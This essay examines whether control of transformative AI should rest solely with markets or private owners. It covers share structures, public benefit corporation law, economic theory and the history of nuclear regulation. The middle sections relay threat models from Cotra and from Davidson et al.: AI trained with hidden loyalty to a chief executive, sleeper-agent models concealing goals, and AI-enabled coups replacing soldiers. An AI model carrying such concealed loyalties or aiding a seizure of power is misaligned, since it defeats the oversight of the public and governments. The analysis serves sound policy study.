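# Who should control transformative AI: markets, private owners or the public

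## What it means to control an AI company

Frontier developers are the few companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Controlling a frontier developer means deciding what it builds, how fast, with what safeguards, and when the public gets it. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman observes that private firms now make many of these decisions, although states keep real power over markets, strategic inputs such as computer chips, and the firms themselves. Investors, founders, suppliers and governments all have some power over a frontier developer, and ownership shares are a poor guide to who makes the final decisions.

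An AI company may have to decide whether to release a model that its sales staff expect to earn billions but its researchers think may be dangerous, perhaps because it breaks into computer systems that nobody told it to touch. Two companies faced roughly this choice in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had paused the general release of new advanced models, despite "costly delays" (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He had also put off training the next model until January, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson,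 2026) quotes him as ready to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". In law, that "we" could refer to several different parties.

### Who could make the decision

The chief executive usually makes the decision, using authority delegated by the board of directors. In Delaware, the state whose law governs Anthropic, OpenAI and most large American companies, the board manages or directs the company's business, so it can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. Shareholders with votes elect and remove directors, and they vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter, but they cannot order the board to release or withhold a product. A majority shareholder who dislikes the board's decision has to replace the directors and let the new ones decide again, although threatening to do so is often enough to change the decision.

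Lenders and suppliers get their power from contracts. A loan agreement can forbid certain actions while the debt is outstanding, and a lender can refuse to lend more. A supplier of computing power can enforce its terms of use and refuse to sell a customer more capacity. The computing contracts in Anthropic's stock-market filing, with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and others, total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Google and SpaceXAI also train models that compete with Anthropic's.

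A regulator has only the powers that a legislature gives it. Chesterman notes that the Trump administration provided for US officials to examine frontier models before release, but companies took part voluntarily. Amodei wants Congress to go further. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's proposal would let regulators block a model's commercial release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

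The state as a whole has less precise means of control. US export controls on advanced chips determine who abroad can train a large model. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of certain closed models, but the next administration declined to enforce them. This kind of power therefore depends a good deal on who holds office. The most extreme option is nationalisation, in which a state takes ownership of a company, or enough control rights to direct it.

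### Money and votes

A share in a company normally carries both economic rights and control rights. Economic rights are the shareholder's claim on the company's profits and on its value if it is sold. Control rights are the power to appoint and remove directors and to make decisions that contracts and laws leave open. When each share has one vote, a shareholder's control rises with their economic stake, so an investor who wants more say has to buy more of the company.

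They come apart under multi-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry far more votes than their part of the company's value. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its founder owns 5% of it. Every share has the same claim on profits, but the founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one. If the founder owns a fraction *s* of the company, the founder's part of the vote is

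*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

If *s* is 0.05 and *k* is 20, the founder holds 1 / 1.95 of the votes, or just over 51%. The founder can then elect every director, even though other shareholders own 95% of the company's value. With ten votes a share, the founder would need to own a little over 9% of the company to do the same.

If releasing the dangerous model would add $10 billion to the company's value, this founder would gain $500 million and the other shareholders $9.5 billion. The founder can therefore hold the model back out of caution while the other shareholders bear 95% of the cost. The founder can also gamble on a release, and if it destroys $40 billion of the company's value, the other shareholders lose $38 billion. Harm to people who own no shares affects these figures only if it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers for the company.

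Dual-class share structures are much older than the AI industry. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's five classes of stock, only one of them for sale to the public, with the arrangements used by Zuckerberg, Musk and the New York Times. Anthropic separates votes from money completely. Its seven founders cast 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single share with no economic rights, and a trust elects most of the board (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)).

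### What directors owe, and to whom

The law limits what directors may aim at, whoever elects them. In a conventional Delaware corporation, they may consider employees, customers or the public only insofar as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Directors still have room to be cautious, because a board that withholds a risky model can usually justify the decision by the risk of lawsuits or a damaged reputation, and courts rarely second-guess such business judgements. The rule matters most when caution would cost the stockholders money even in the long run, and when the company is up for sale. Under a 1986 precedent known as Revlon, directors who sell control of a company must seek the best value reasonably available for its stockholders.

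A public benefit corporation, by contrast, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware introduced the form in 2013 and made it easier to adopt in 2020 by lowering the shareholder vote required to convert (Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022)). Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. OpenAI moved to the form from a nonprofit board in a restructuring completed in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

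How much the form constrains anybody depends on who can enforce it, and here the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* is not demanding:

- Directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they must balance. A person whom the company's model harms cannot sue on the ground that the board struck the balance badly (though other law, such as product liability, may still help).
- Only shareholders can bring such a suit, and together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million where that is less.
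- A director whose decision is informed and disinterested satisfies the duty, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve the decision.
- The company must report on its public purpose every two years, but only to its stockholders. Publication and outside certification are optional.

The $2 million alternative matters a great deal for a very large company. Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion soon after its listing in November 2026, according to Scripps News. Two per cent of that would be $26 billion, which few investors could hold, whereas a small fund could hold $2 million. A lawsuit is therefore possible, but only shareholders can bring it. The statute also sets no special majority for abandoning the form, so the board and a majority of the votes can remove the public purpose unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

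No court had ruled on these directors' duties until 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case. A privately held public benefit corporation needed money and borrowed it from two existing investors. The lenders could exchange the debt for shares, raising their stake in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, and the court dismissed their claims. It held that directors of a public benefit corporation who sell control must balance all three interests rather than aim only for the best price, and it applied the protection for informed and disinterested decisions.

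The plaintiffs had complained mainly about money, arguing that the committee had not properly tested the market for a better offer. The ruling therefore gives little indication of how a court would treat a board that neglects its public purpose. It also left open whether judges may examine a sale more closely than they did here, but the law firm Akerman already advises that the statutory protection gives defendants a "potent basis" for having such suits dismissed early. On this evidence, the public benefit form mainly protects boards from lawsuits. A board can keep a lucrative model off the market at its shareholders' expense with little risk of losing in court, and it runs little more risk if it releases the model.

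### Capital markets, individual owners and competitors

These legal pieces let us distinguish two answers to the question of who decides. One is capital-market control, meaning influence over a company through share votes, the share price and the company's need to raise money. Where each share has one vote, a falling price attracts a buyer, who can acquire the votes and replace the board. Multi-class shares remove that threat. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a tender offer or an attempt to vote directors out (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying CNBC).

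Investors without votes can still withhold money. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing, which KTVU reported was the largest initial public offering on record, but the company warned in its prospectus that it might need more financing "sooner than expected". A company in that position has to care what investors think of a six-week delay, however its founders vote. The Delaware lenders went further and used a company's need for cash to secure a path to majority ownership.

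The second answer is control by individual owners, where one person or a small group holds enough votes to choose the board whatever other investors want. Under the first answer, the company releases the dangerous model if investors, taken together, expect to gain by it. Under the second, it does so if the founder thinks it should. Real companies mix the two. A founder with 51% of the votes but no money, for example, has limited control because the company needs outside investors.

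Product-market competition, or rivalry for customers, limits what any one company can do on its own. It does not determine who makes a company's decisions, but it changes what the company stands to lose from them, whether a founder or a board of fund managers is in charge. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mathur reports that Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind the American ones.

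Writers disagree about whether this limit is welcome. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, regards concentrated power as the greatest risk and thinks several competing developers are much safer than one, though he would reconsider if he believed that a single model could threaten human extinction. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, argue that the same rivalry leads a company that recognises a danger to conclude that it cannot slow down, because a competitor will not. Both effects can occur at once, since customers who can leave discourage a company from abusing its position but also give it a reason to move quickly.

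### Transformative AI and the claim under examination

Who controls a company rarely interests anyone outside the business press. Frontier AI developers are an exception because they are trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. No such AI exists yet, and people disagree about how near it is.

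Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that in four years, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to its model Claude, and said that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and lines of code are an imperfect measure of useful work. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats the figures and adds that no AI system yet designs and builds its own successors without people. In November, an Anthropic mathematician said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to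 Halt AI Race Grow* reported it.

Revenue has grown as AI has become more capable. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier, according to figures Kahawatungu takes from the company's filing. Anthropic and OpenAI lead, Google is close behind, and Meta and SpaceXAI are spending heavily to keep up.

AI companies may eventually have AI powerful enough to remake an economy or overpower a state. The claim under examination is that control over such AI should not rest solely with financial markets or individual owners.

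The word "solely" makes this a modest claim. It allows for private companies, listed shares and rich founders, so long as some other party also has a real say. Somebody could accept it and still completely reject state ownership of AI, which Ackerman (2026) proposes in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Someone like Worstall would have to reject the claim. In *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, he favours privatising AI entirely, because he thinks people who want money are eventually satisfied, unlike those who want power over others.

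If the claim is read too loosely, though, it is already true, because every AI company is subject to criminal law, taxes and lawsuits, so nobody has strictly sole control. To be worth discussing, the claim has to mean that a party other than investors and owners can lawfully stop or change the company's decision before a dangerous model is trained or released. The claim does not require that party to be public. A private trust with no financial interest in the company would qualify if it could overrule the founders and shareholders, even though voters had not chosen its trustees and could not remove them.

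## The argument against leaving control to markets or owners, and the case for it

The argument that control over transformative AI should not rest solely with financial markets or individual owners has four premises:

1. Whoever controls such AI has power over people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the company that built it.
2. Contracts and existing law leave its most important uses open, so the holders of control rights decide them.
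3. Investors and owners do not have to answer to the people affected.
4. Anyone with power of that kind should be accountable to the people subject to it.

The first premise is mostly a forecast, the second and third concern law and incentives, and the fourth is a moral judgement. If all four are true, somebody besides investors and owners needs a say. The fourth premise requires slightly more than the claim does, because a private trust would also be unaccountable if nobody outside the company could question or replace its trustees.

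### Power over people outside the company

Every large company has some power over outsiders. A factory can pollute a river, for example, but the people downstream can sue. The first premise must be about a stronger kind of power, and *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a company might gain it.

Cotra starts with people's growing dependence on AI. Software developers already need AI to find and patch the security flaws that other people's AI can discover. She expects that people will also need AI to defend against fraud, propaganda and armed drones, until police forces and armies cannot protect anyone without it. Whose AI they use will then matter a great deal. For now they have a choice, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

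That choice could disappear if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Suppose two companies follow exactly the same path, with one of them *L* months behind. If *f*(*t*) is the leader's capability at time *t*, the gap between them is

*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − *L*),

which is roughly *L* multiplied by the current speed of progress. As an illustration, take a lead of three months. At today's speed, the follower lacks three months' worth of progress. If progress becomes ten times faster, the same lead is worth two and a half years of progress at the old speed, even though the follower is no further behind on the calendar.

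"AI research parity" is roughly the point at which AI systems match human researchers at improving AI. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months at that point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Neither human institutions nor other AI systems could then defend against it. If that AI were Claude, for example, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection.

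In this position, the company could sell its AI to the police and the military but train it to be loyal to the chief executive, which would be like filling the government with double agents. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to design weapons that threaten the US military.

The scenario therefore requires a lead of a few months at research parity and very fast progress afterwards. The leading companies already have leads of about that size over some of their rivals. Such fast progress is hypothetical, since no AI system yet designs and builds its successors without people. Cotra does not specify how fast it would have to be. If it took several years to get from research parity to vastly superhuman AI, a three-month lead would give little advantage, and competitors and governments would have time to respond. To take the weapons route, a company would also have to manufacture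 the weapons in quantity before any military power noticed and objected.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think the danger of a coup is much greater if a single project dominates, but still serious if several companies have similar AI. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to seize power.

To explain why existing checks might fail, they start with the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. A sufficiently capable AI workforce could replace all of these people. A head of state could then push for military and government AI that obeys him personally, whatever the constitution says. If the public went on strike, AI could do the strikers' work.

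A chief executive could take a less visible route by directing the AI systems that do his company's research to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually the armed forces would buy and deploy a model that had it. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. Government testers might well miss a hidden loyalty, especially if the company's technology were far ahead of their own.

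A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it for hacking, political strategy and weapons research. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could have enough computing power in 2030 to run between one million and ten billion AI workers. They divide the computing power they expect the company to have, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of what a human brain does, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and assume that AI uses computation as efficiently as a brain. The group might not need to defeat a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

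That calculation spans a factor of 10,000, so it is a poor forecast. All three routes require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields like weapons development and cyber offence, and the loyalty routes also require governments to install it in important positions. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. But their point about checks does not depend on any of these numbers, because people's refusal to obey a ruler protects no one if he no longer needs them.

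Specialists rank concentrated power among the leading risks of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise their own over several rounds. Power centralisation came fourth out of 24 risks by expected severity, scoring 3.47 out of 5, only just behind the three risks above it, which all scored 3.49. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it by 2030 at 18% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 11% if they took pragmatic precautions. When each expert chose three top concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

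These figures support the coup scenarios less than they appear to. The category combined centralised power with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate the risk highly while thinking mainly of inequality. "Catastrophic" included any financial loss above $100 billion, which is less than a tenth of Anthropic's market value.

### What contracts leave open

The second premise would be false if it meant that dangerous uses of AI were generally legal, because existing law already forbids coups, fraud and breaking into other people's computers. The premise is more convincing about earlier decisions, such as how much testing a company should do before it releases a model, who inside the company may use a model that nobody outside has seen, and whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. The law only partly governs these decisions, and no customer can write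 a contract that covers everything a general-purpose AI might do.

The standard economic approach to this problem comes from Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), who asked in *The Proper Scope of Government* when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. Their main example was prisons. A prison manager can look for ways to reduce costs that also make the prison worse, such as hiring cheaper guards, or for ways to improve it. Nobody can specify these changes in a contract beforehand, so the outcome depends on who has the right to approve them.

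Let *c* be the money saved by a cost cut, *b* the damage it does to quality, and *q* the value of an improvement after paying for it. Society's gain, before counting the manager's effort, is *c* − *b* + *q*. A private owner can make the cut without permission and keeps all of *c*. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to bargain with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that they split the gain equally. The private owner therefore receives

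*c* + *q*/2.

A public employee needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the employee and still use part of the idea. If only a fraction *m* of the gain depends on keeping the employee, then equal bargaining gives the employee

(*m*/2)(*c* − *b* + *q*).

Private owners put too much effort into cutting costs because their payoff does not include the damage *b* that cost-cutting causes. A public employee's payoff does include it, but the employee receives at most half of any gain, and usually less, so has little reason to look for ways to cut costs or make improvements. Private owners also underinvest in improvements, because they get only half the value, but less severely than public employees do. The more damage cost-cutting can do, the stronger the case for public provision.

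In an example with invented numbers, an AI company can skip a set of safety tests, which saves the owner 10 and costs outsiders 30. It can also develop an innovation worth 40 to society, but only a private owner would have enough incentive to do so.

| Arrangement | Effect of the cut | Value of the innovation | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | 10 − 30 = −20 | 40 | 20 |
| Public ownership | 0 | 0 | 0 |
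| Private ownership, with an outsider able to forbid the cut | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Private ownership is better than public ownership here, even though the owner makes the harmful cut. Public ownership becomes the better of the two only if the harm to outsiders exceeds 50. The best result comes from keeping the company private and giving someone else the power to forbid the cut, provided this oversight reduces the innovation's value by less than 20. People who fear catastrophic harm and people who fear lost innovation can therefore accept the same model while disagreeing about the numbers.

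The example goes beyond the original theory. Hart and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, though they say the opposite case is easy to analyse. In their model, the government buys the service and bargains on society's behalf. But most customers of frontier developers are private, so the outsiders who bear the harm are not party to the contract, which gives the owner less reason to consider them.

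Hart and colleagues also assume at first that the government wants what is best for society, and consider corruption and patronage only later. That is a large assumption to make about an official in charge of transformative AI. Hart and colleagues explain public managers' weak incentives by assuming that these managers are easier to replace. A later reply, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, instead attributes the weak incentives to the managers' lack of control rights and to soft budget constraints, meaning that a government tends to rescue its own organisations when they overspend. If that is right, a state AI laboratory could not fix these weak incentives by offering its managers secure jobs.

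### Whom investors and owners answer to

The third premise is too strong if taken literally. Companies can lose lawsuits and customers, and some have voluntarily held back models. Large pension funds own shares across the whole economy, so they would lose money if one AI company badly damaged the rest of it. But these pressures apply only to harm that somebody can prove in court or that reduces the value of a portfolio. An owner who protects outsiders out of conscience is free to stop, and under the Delaware statute, outsiders cannot sue a company for neglecting its public purpose.

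The Delphi experts saw a similar mismatch. They rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but assigned the most responsibility for addressing them to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues connect this to the economics of competition, in which a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the cost itself while the benefit is spread across society. The ratings are opinions about who ought to act, so they do not prove that developers will fail to act, but the economic explanation does describe an incentive to do too little.

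The fourth premise faces a different objection, which is that free societies tolerate a lot of private power that nobody voted for. A newspaper owner can influence millions of people, and a drug company can decide which diseases to study. Most people accept this because readers can buy another newspaper and courts can punish a drug company that breaks the law. The premise is therefore most convincing when people cannot escape somebody's power and public institutions cannot restrain it. Today's chatbots do not give companies that kind of power, but the company at the end of Cotra's scenario would have it.

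Accountability also need not mean that the public votes on each model. Cotra is interested in two rules, both of which would leave the companies in private hands:

- Companies would have to offer for sale any model that they use internally, so that no company could keep a decisive advantage to itself.
- Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise.

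Both rules would need a third party to verify compliance. The first would force a company either to sell a model or to stop using it, even though a model too dangerous to release may still be useful for research inside the company. The second, which requires models to obey the law, would protect well against a chief executive but less well against a ruler who can rewrite the law.

### Dispersed knowledge and government control

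One argument for leaving decisions to markets is about knowledge. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what customers want this week, and a haulier knows which lorry is half empty. Much of this knowledge is out of date by the time it reaches a planner, and some of it is hard to put into words. The same applies to AI, since the people who know whether a model is useful in a hospital or a law office mostly work there.

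Adam Thierer applies this way of thinking to AI policy in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns companies outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which companies try different ideas and customers reveal which ones work. Officials who co-owned AI companies, he argues, would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He also argues that past government control of communications technologies shows the danger to free speech and freedom generally.

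This is a strong case against having officials direct research, but the four premises do not require them to do so. Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations to public ownership. He is much less likely to accept government power to stop particular models. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman objected in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill envisioned "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation".

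The discovery argument works best when mistakes are small and the people who make them bear the losses. A company that launches a useless product loses money, and everybody learns something. If a company releases a model that causes a catastrophe, outsiders suffer most of the harm, and the lesson comes too late to be of much use.

AI may also weaken the basis of Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, that AI makes centralised decisions more feasible in two ways. It turns local, unspoken knowledge into data that a company can copy and move, and it increases how much information a headquarters can process.

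They show this with a model of a headquarters and *N* local managers, in which the headquarters can process information about only *K* of the managers' sites. Coordination from the centre multiplies the productivity of a manager's effort by λ, while α, between 0 and 1, measures how much of that productivity a manager could achieve alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

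λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose a chain has ten shops and α is 0.5. If headquarters can process information from five of them, coordination has to multiply productivity by more than about 3.2 for the condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters process information from all ten, a little over 1.6 is enough. Central ownership can still be better below these thresholds, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

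The early evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review is consistent with this, although much of it concerns ordinary information technology. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and bake. The four largest companies' share of American retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, though many things besides computers changed retail in those decades. The chapter also gives reasons some decisions would stay local, including rare situations with little data, communication delays, and laws that require a human to decide.

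This result doesn't help either side of the debate over control very much. A government planner with transformative AI would know more than the planners Hayek criticised, which weakens his argument that planners lack the knowledge they need. But a giant private company would gain the same advantage, so private ownership would no longer guarantee that many different people make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that concentrated economic power can become political power through lobbying and control over the information people see. They think that whether this concentration becomes a political problem depends less on centralisation itself than on how the powerful are held to account.

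### Whether rivalry already disperses power

If several companies stay close in capability, perhaps none will ever have the power the first premise describes. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay published by the *Minnesota Law Review*, makes the economic part of this case. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could, as often happened with railways. The essay argues that AI is not such a market, although it resembles one because training a leading model is very expensive and each answer from it costs very little.

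Goldstein and Salib conclude that the resemblance is misleading. Training the best model is extremely expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap, so followers keep turning the previous best model into a commodity. They also do not expect having the most users, and therefore the most data, to extend the largest company's lead, because progress now depends more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting problems in virtual environments that engineers build. They argue that a little market power may even be useful, since the prospect of profit encourages innovation, and that the best response to it for now would be to do nothing.

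The record so far supports them. According to Goldstein and Salib, Meta, DeepSeek and other open-source developers have consistently offered models, many of them free to use, that would have been among the best in the world six months earlier. Together with the narrow gaps between the leading companies, this is good evidence that nobody has yet secured a lasting advantage, though it is less useful for predicting whether somebody will.

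Whether a six-month delay is reassuring depends on how fast AI will progress, the same unknown as in Cotra's scenario. At today's speed, a follower six months behind is a real competitor. If progress were ten times faster, as in the illustration above, those six months would equal five years of progress at today's speed. The essay's evidence predates any such acceleration, so someone who expects one can accept all of it and still worry about a six-month delay.

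Goldstein and Salib also restrict their analysis to AI models, leaving out chips and cloud computing, where a few suppliers could still have a great deal of power over developers. Companies can also be powerful without a monopoly. In one future the two sketch, AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin profit margins but are still "immensely powerful". Competition in that world would give customers a choice of supplier, but it would give people who bought nothing no more say than before.

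Deliberately keeping the companies level would also be hard. Cotra argues that nobody knows how to engineer this precisely, and that a closer race leaves each company less time to make sure its AI stays under human control.

### The danger of a state monopoly

A government that merged the leading developers into one national project would end the rivalry between them, but it would also give the most capable AI to people who already command the army and the police. A reader of Cotra's essay commented that such a merger was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it had its own problems of safety and concentrated power. Governments can already put heavy pressure on companies without owning them.

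Davidson and colleagues take this danger as seriously as the danger from company executives. They recommend that governments avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers, and they want rules that prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Elections can hold a government accountable only if somebody will remove a leader who loses and refuses to go. If AI that obeys the leader has replaced the soldiers and officials who would do that, the election result may not matter.

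Public ownership does not require a single developer. Hart and colleagues point out that several state-owned companies can compete with one another, and that a private company can be a monopoly. A country could have three public AI laboratories, or one private one. The number of developers may matter more than ownership for preventing a coup, while ownership matters more for which harms the developers ignore.

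Even a well-behaved democratic government would satisfy the fourth premise only for its own citizens. Davidson and colleagues think very rapid progress could give the country with the best AI extreme dominance over all others. People elsewhere would then be subject to that country's AI without a vote in its elections, much as they are now subject to its companies' AI without owning shares in those companies.

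## Nuclear energy, genetic engineering and encryption: how earlier dual-use technologies were controlled

At the end of the Second World War, only the United States had an atomic bomb, which gave it the kind of lead that Davidson and colleagues fear one country might gain from AI. Within a year, Congress had made the federal government the owner of nearly all American nuclear technology, and American diplomats had proposed that an international body own such technology worldwide. The American law survived with large changes, but the international proposal never took effect.

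Nuclear energy, genetic engineering and encryption are all dual-use technologies, meaning they have both valuable civilian uses and dangerous or military ones. Governments had much more control over nuclear energy than over the other two. Control was easier when a technology needed a scarce physical input, when one buyer or funder dominated, when few organisations could build it, and when nobody was yet making money from it.

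### What Congress took into public ownership in 1946

The US Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it control of four things:

- Fissile material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. All of it became the Commission's property. The Commission could distribute some for research, medicine or licensed industrial use, but never enough for one applicant to build a bomb.
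- Production plants. Nobody else could own a plant able to make a bomb's worth of material within a reasonable time. Companies could run the Commission's plants under contract, with frequent inspections.
- Inventions. Congress abolished patents on anything useful only for making fissile material or nuclear weapons, and compensated the owners. Owners of other important nuclear patents had to license them for a reasonable royalty.
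- Information. All data about making weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power was secret unless the Commission decided otherwise. Anyone who passed such data on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

Private owners could keep their uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell it once they had mined it. Only the Commission could make weapons, and it needed the president's consent at least once a year. Congress was also wary of private monopolies, so it required the Commission to refuse or restrict any industrial licence that might help one company dominate the field.

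President Harry Truman defended a government monopoly in a letter to Senator Brien McMahon in February 1946, while Congress was still considering the bill (published by the Truman Library). He wrote that "the disadvantages of Government monopoly are small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else own or produce materials that affected the safety of the whole nation. This is close to the first premise of the argument about AI, that whoever controls the technology has power over everybody else. Truman did want companies to develop civilian devices, and he called the benefits of atomic energy "the heritage of the people". But Congress passed the law as tension with the Soviet Union was growing, and the law emphasised weapons and secrecy, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010).

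Public ownership was easier to establish because there was hardly any industry to nationalise. The Commission inherited its monopoly from the army's wartime bomb project, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the bitter argument at the time was over whether soldiers or civilians should run it. The patent rules annoyed defenders of private enterprise, some of whom called them "socialistic". In an article quoted by Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, Byron Miller, who helped write the law, answered that taxpayers had paid for the entire field.

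Congress also provided for oversight of the new owner, the Commission. The president nominated the five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A bipartisan joint committee of eighteen members of Congress had a right to full and current information about the Commission's work. Ordinary citizens had no such right, and the secrecy rules left them little information for judging the Commission.

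### What Congress gave back, and what it kept

In 1954, Congress opened nuclear energy to private companies, even though the danger remained and the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen device. Walker and Wellock attribute the change mostly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would build a civilian nuclear industry first. One commissioner warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that would determine which side countries that needed energy joined. People now often cite a race as a reason to leave AI companies alone, but in the nuclear case it led the government first to monopolise the technology and then to share it.

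The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under licence. It also gave them access to technical data and narrowed the ban on patents to weapons. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. To get a licence, a company had to satisfy the Atomic Energy Commission first that its design was safe enough to build, and then that the finished plant was safe enough to run.

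The Commission now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock show how badly these jobs conflicted. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex design than the usual water-cooled ones, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's panel of outside safety experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission refused to show the panel's report to Michigan's governor and offered it to the congressional committee only in confidence. It then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before the reactor opened. Some of the fuel melted in 1966, but nobody outside the plant was harmed.

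The Commission was a public body with Senate-approved members, but it behaved much like a company with a product to launch. In 1957 Congress required the panel's reports to be public and ordered public hearings on every reactor application. In 1974 Congress broke up the Commission and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Companies also feared being sued. Private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get but too little for a serious accident. A General Electric executive told Congress that his company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover. Senator Clinton Anderson chose that figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check".

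The industry now provides the money itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute, up to $165.9 million per reactor including a surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the limit for one accident, in billions of dollars, is

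0.5 + 95 × 0.1659 ≈ 16.3.

Above that limit the companies owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay the rest. Media reports put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, at more than $90 billion. The limit for a similar accident at a single American site would be $47.8 billion.

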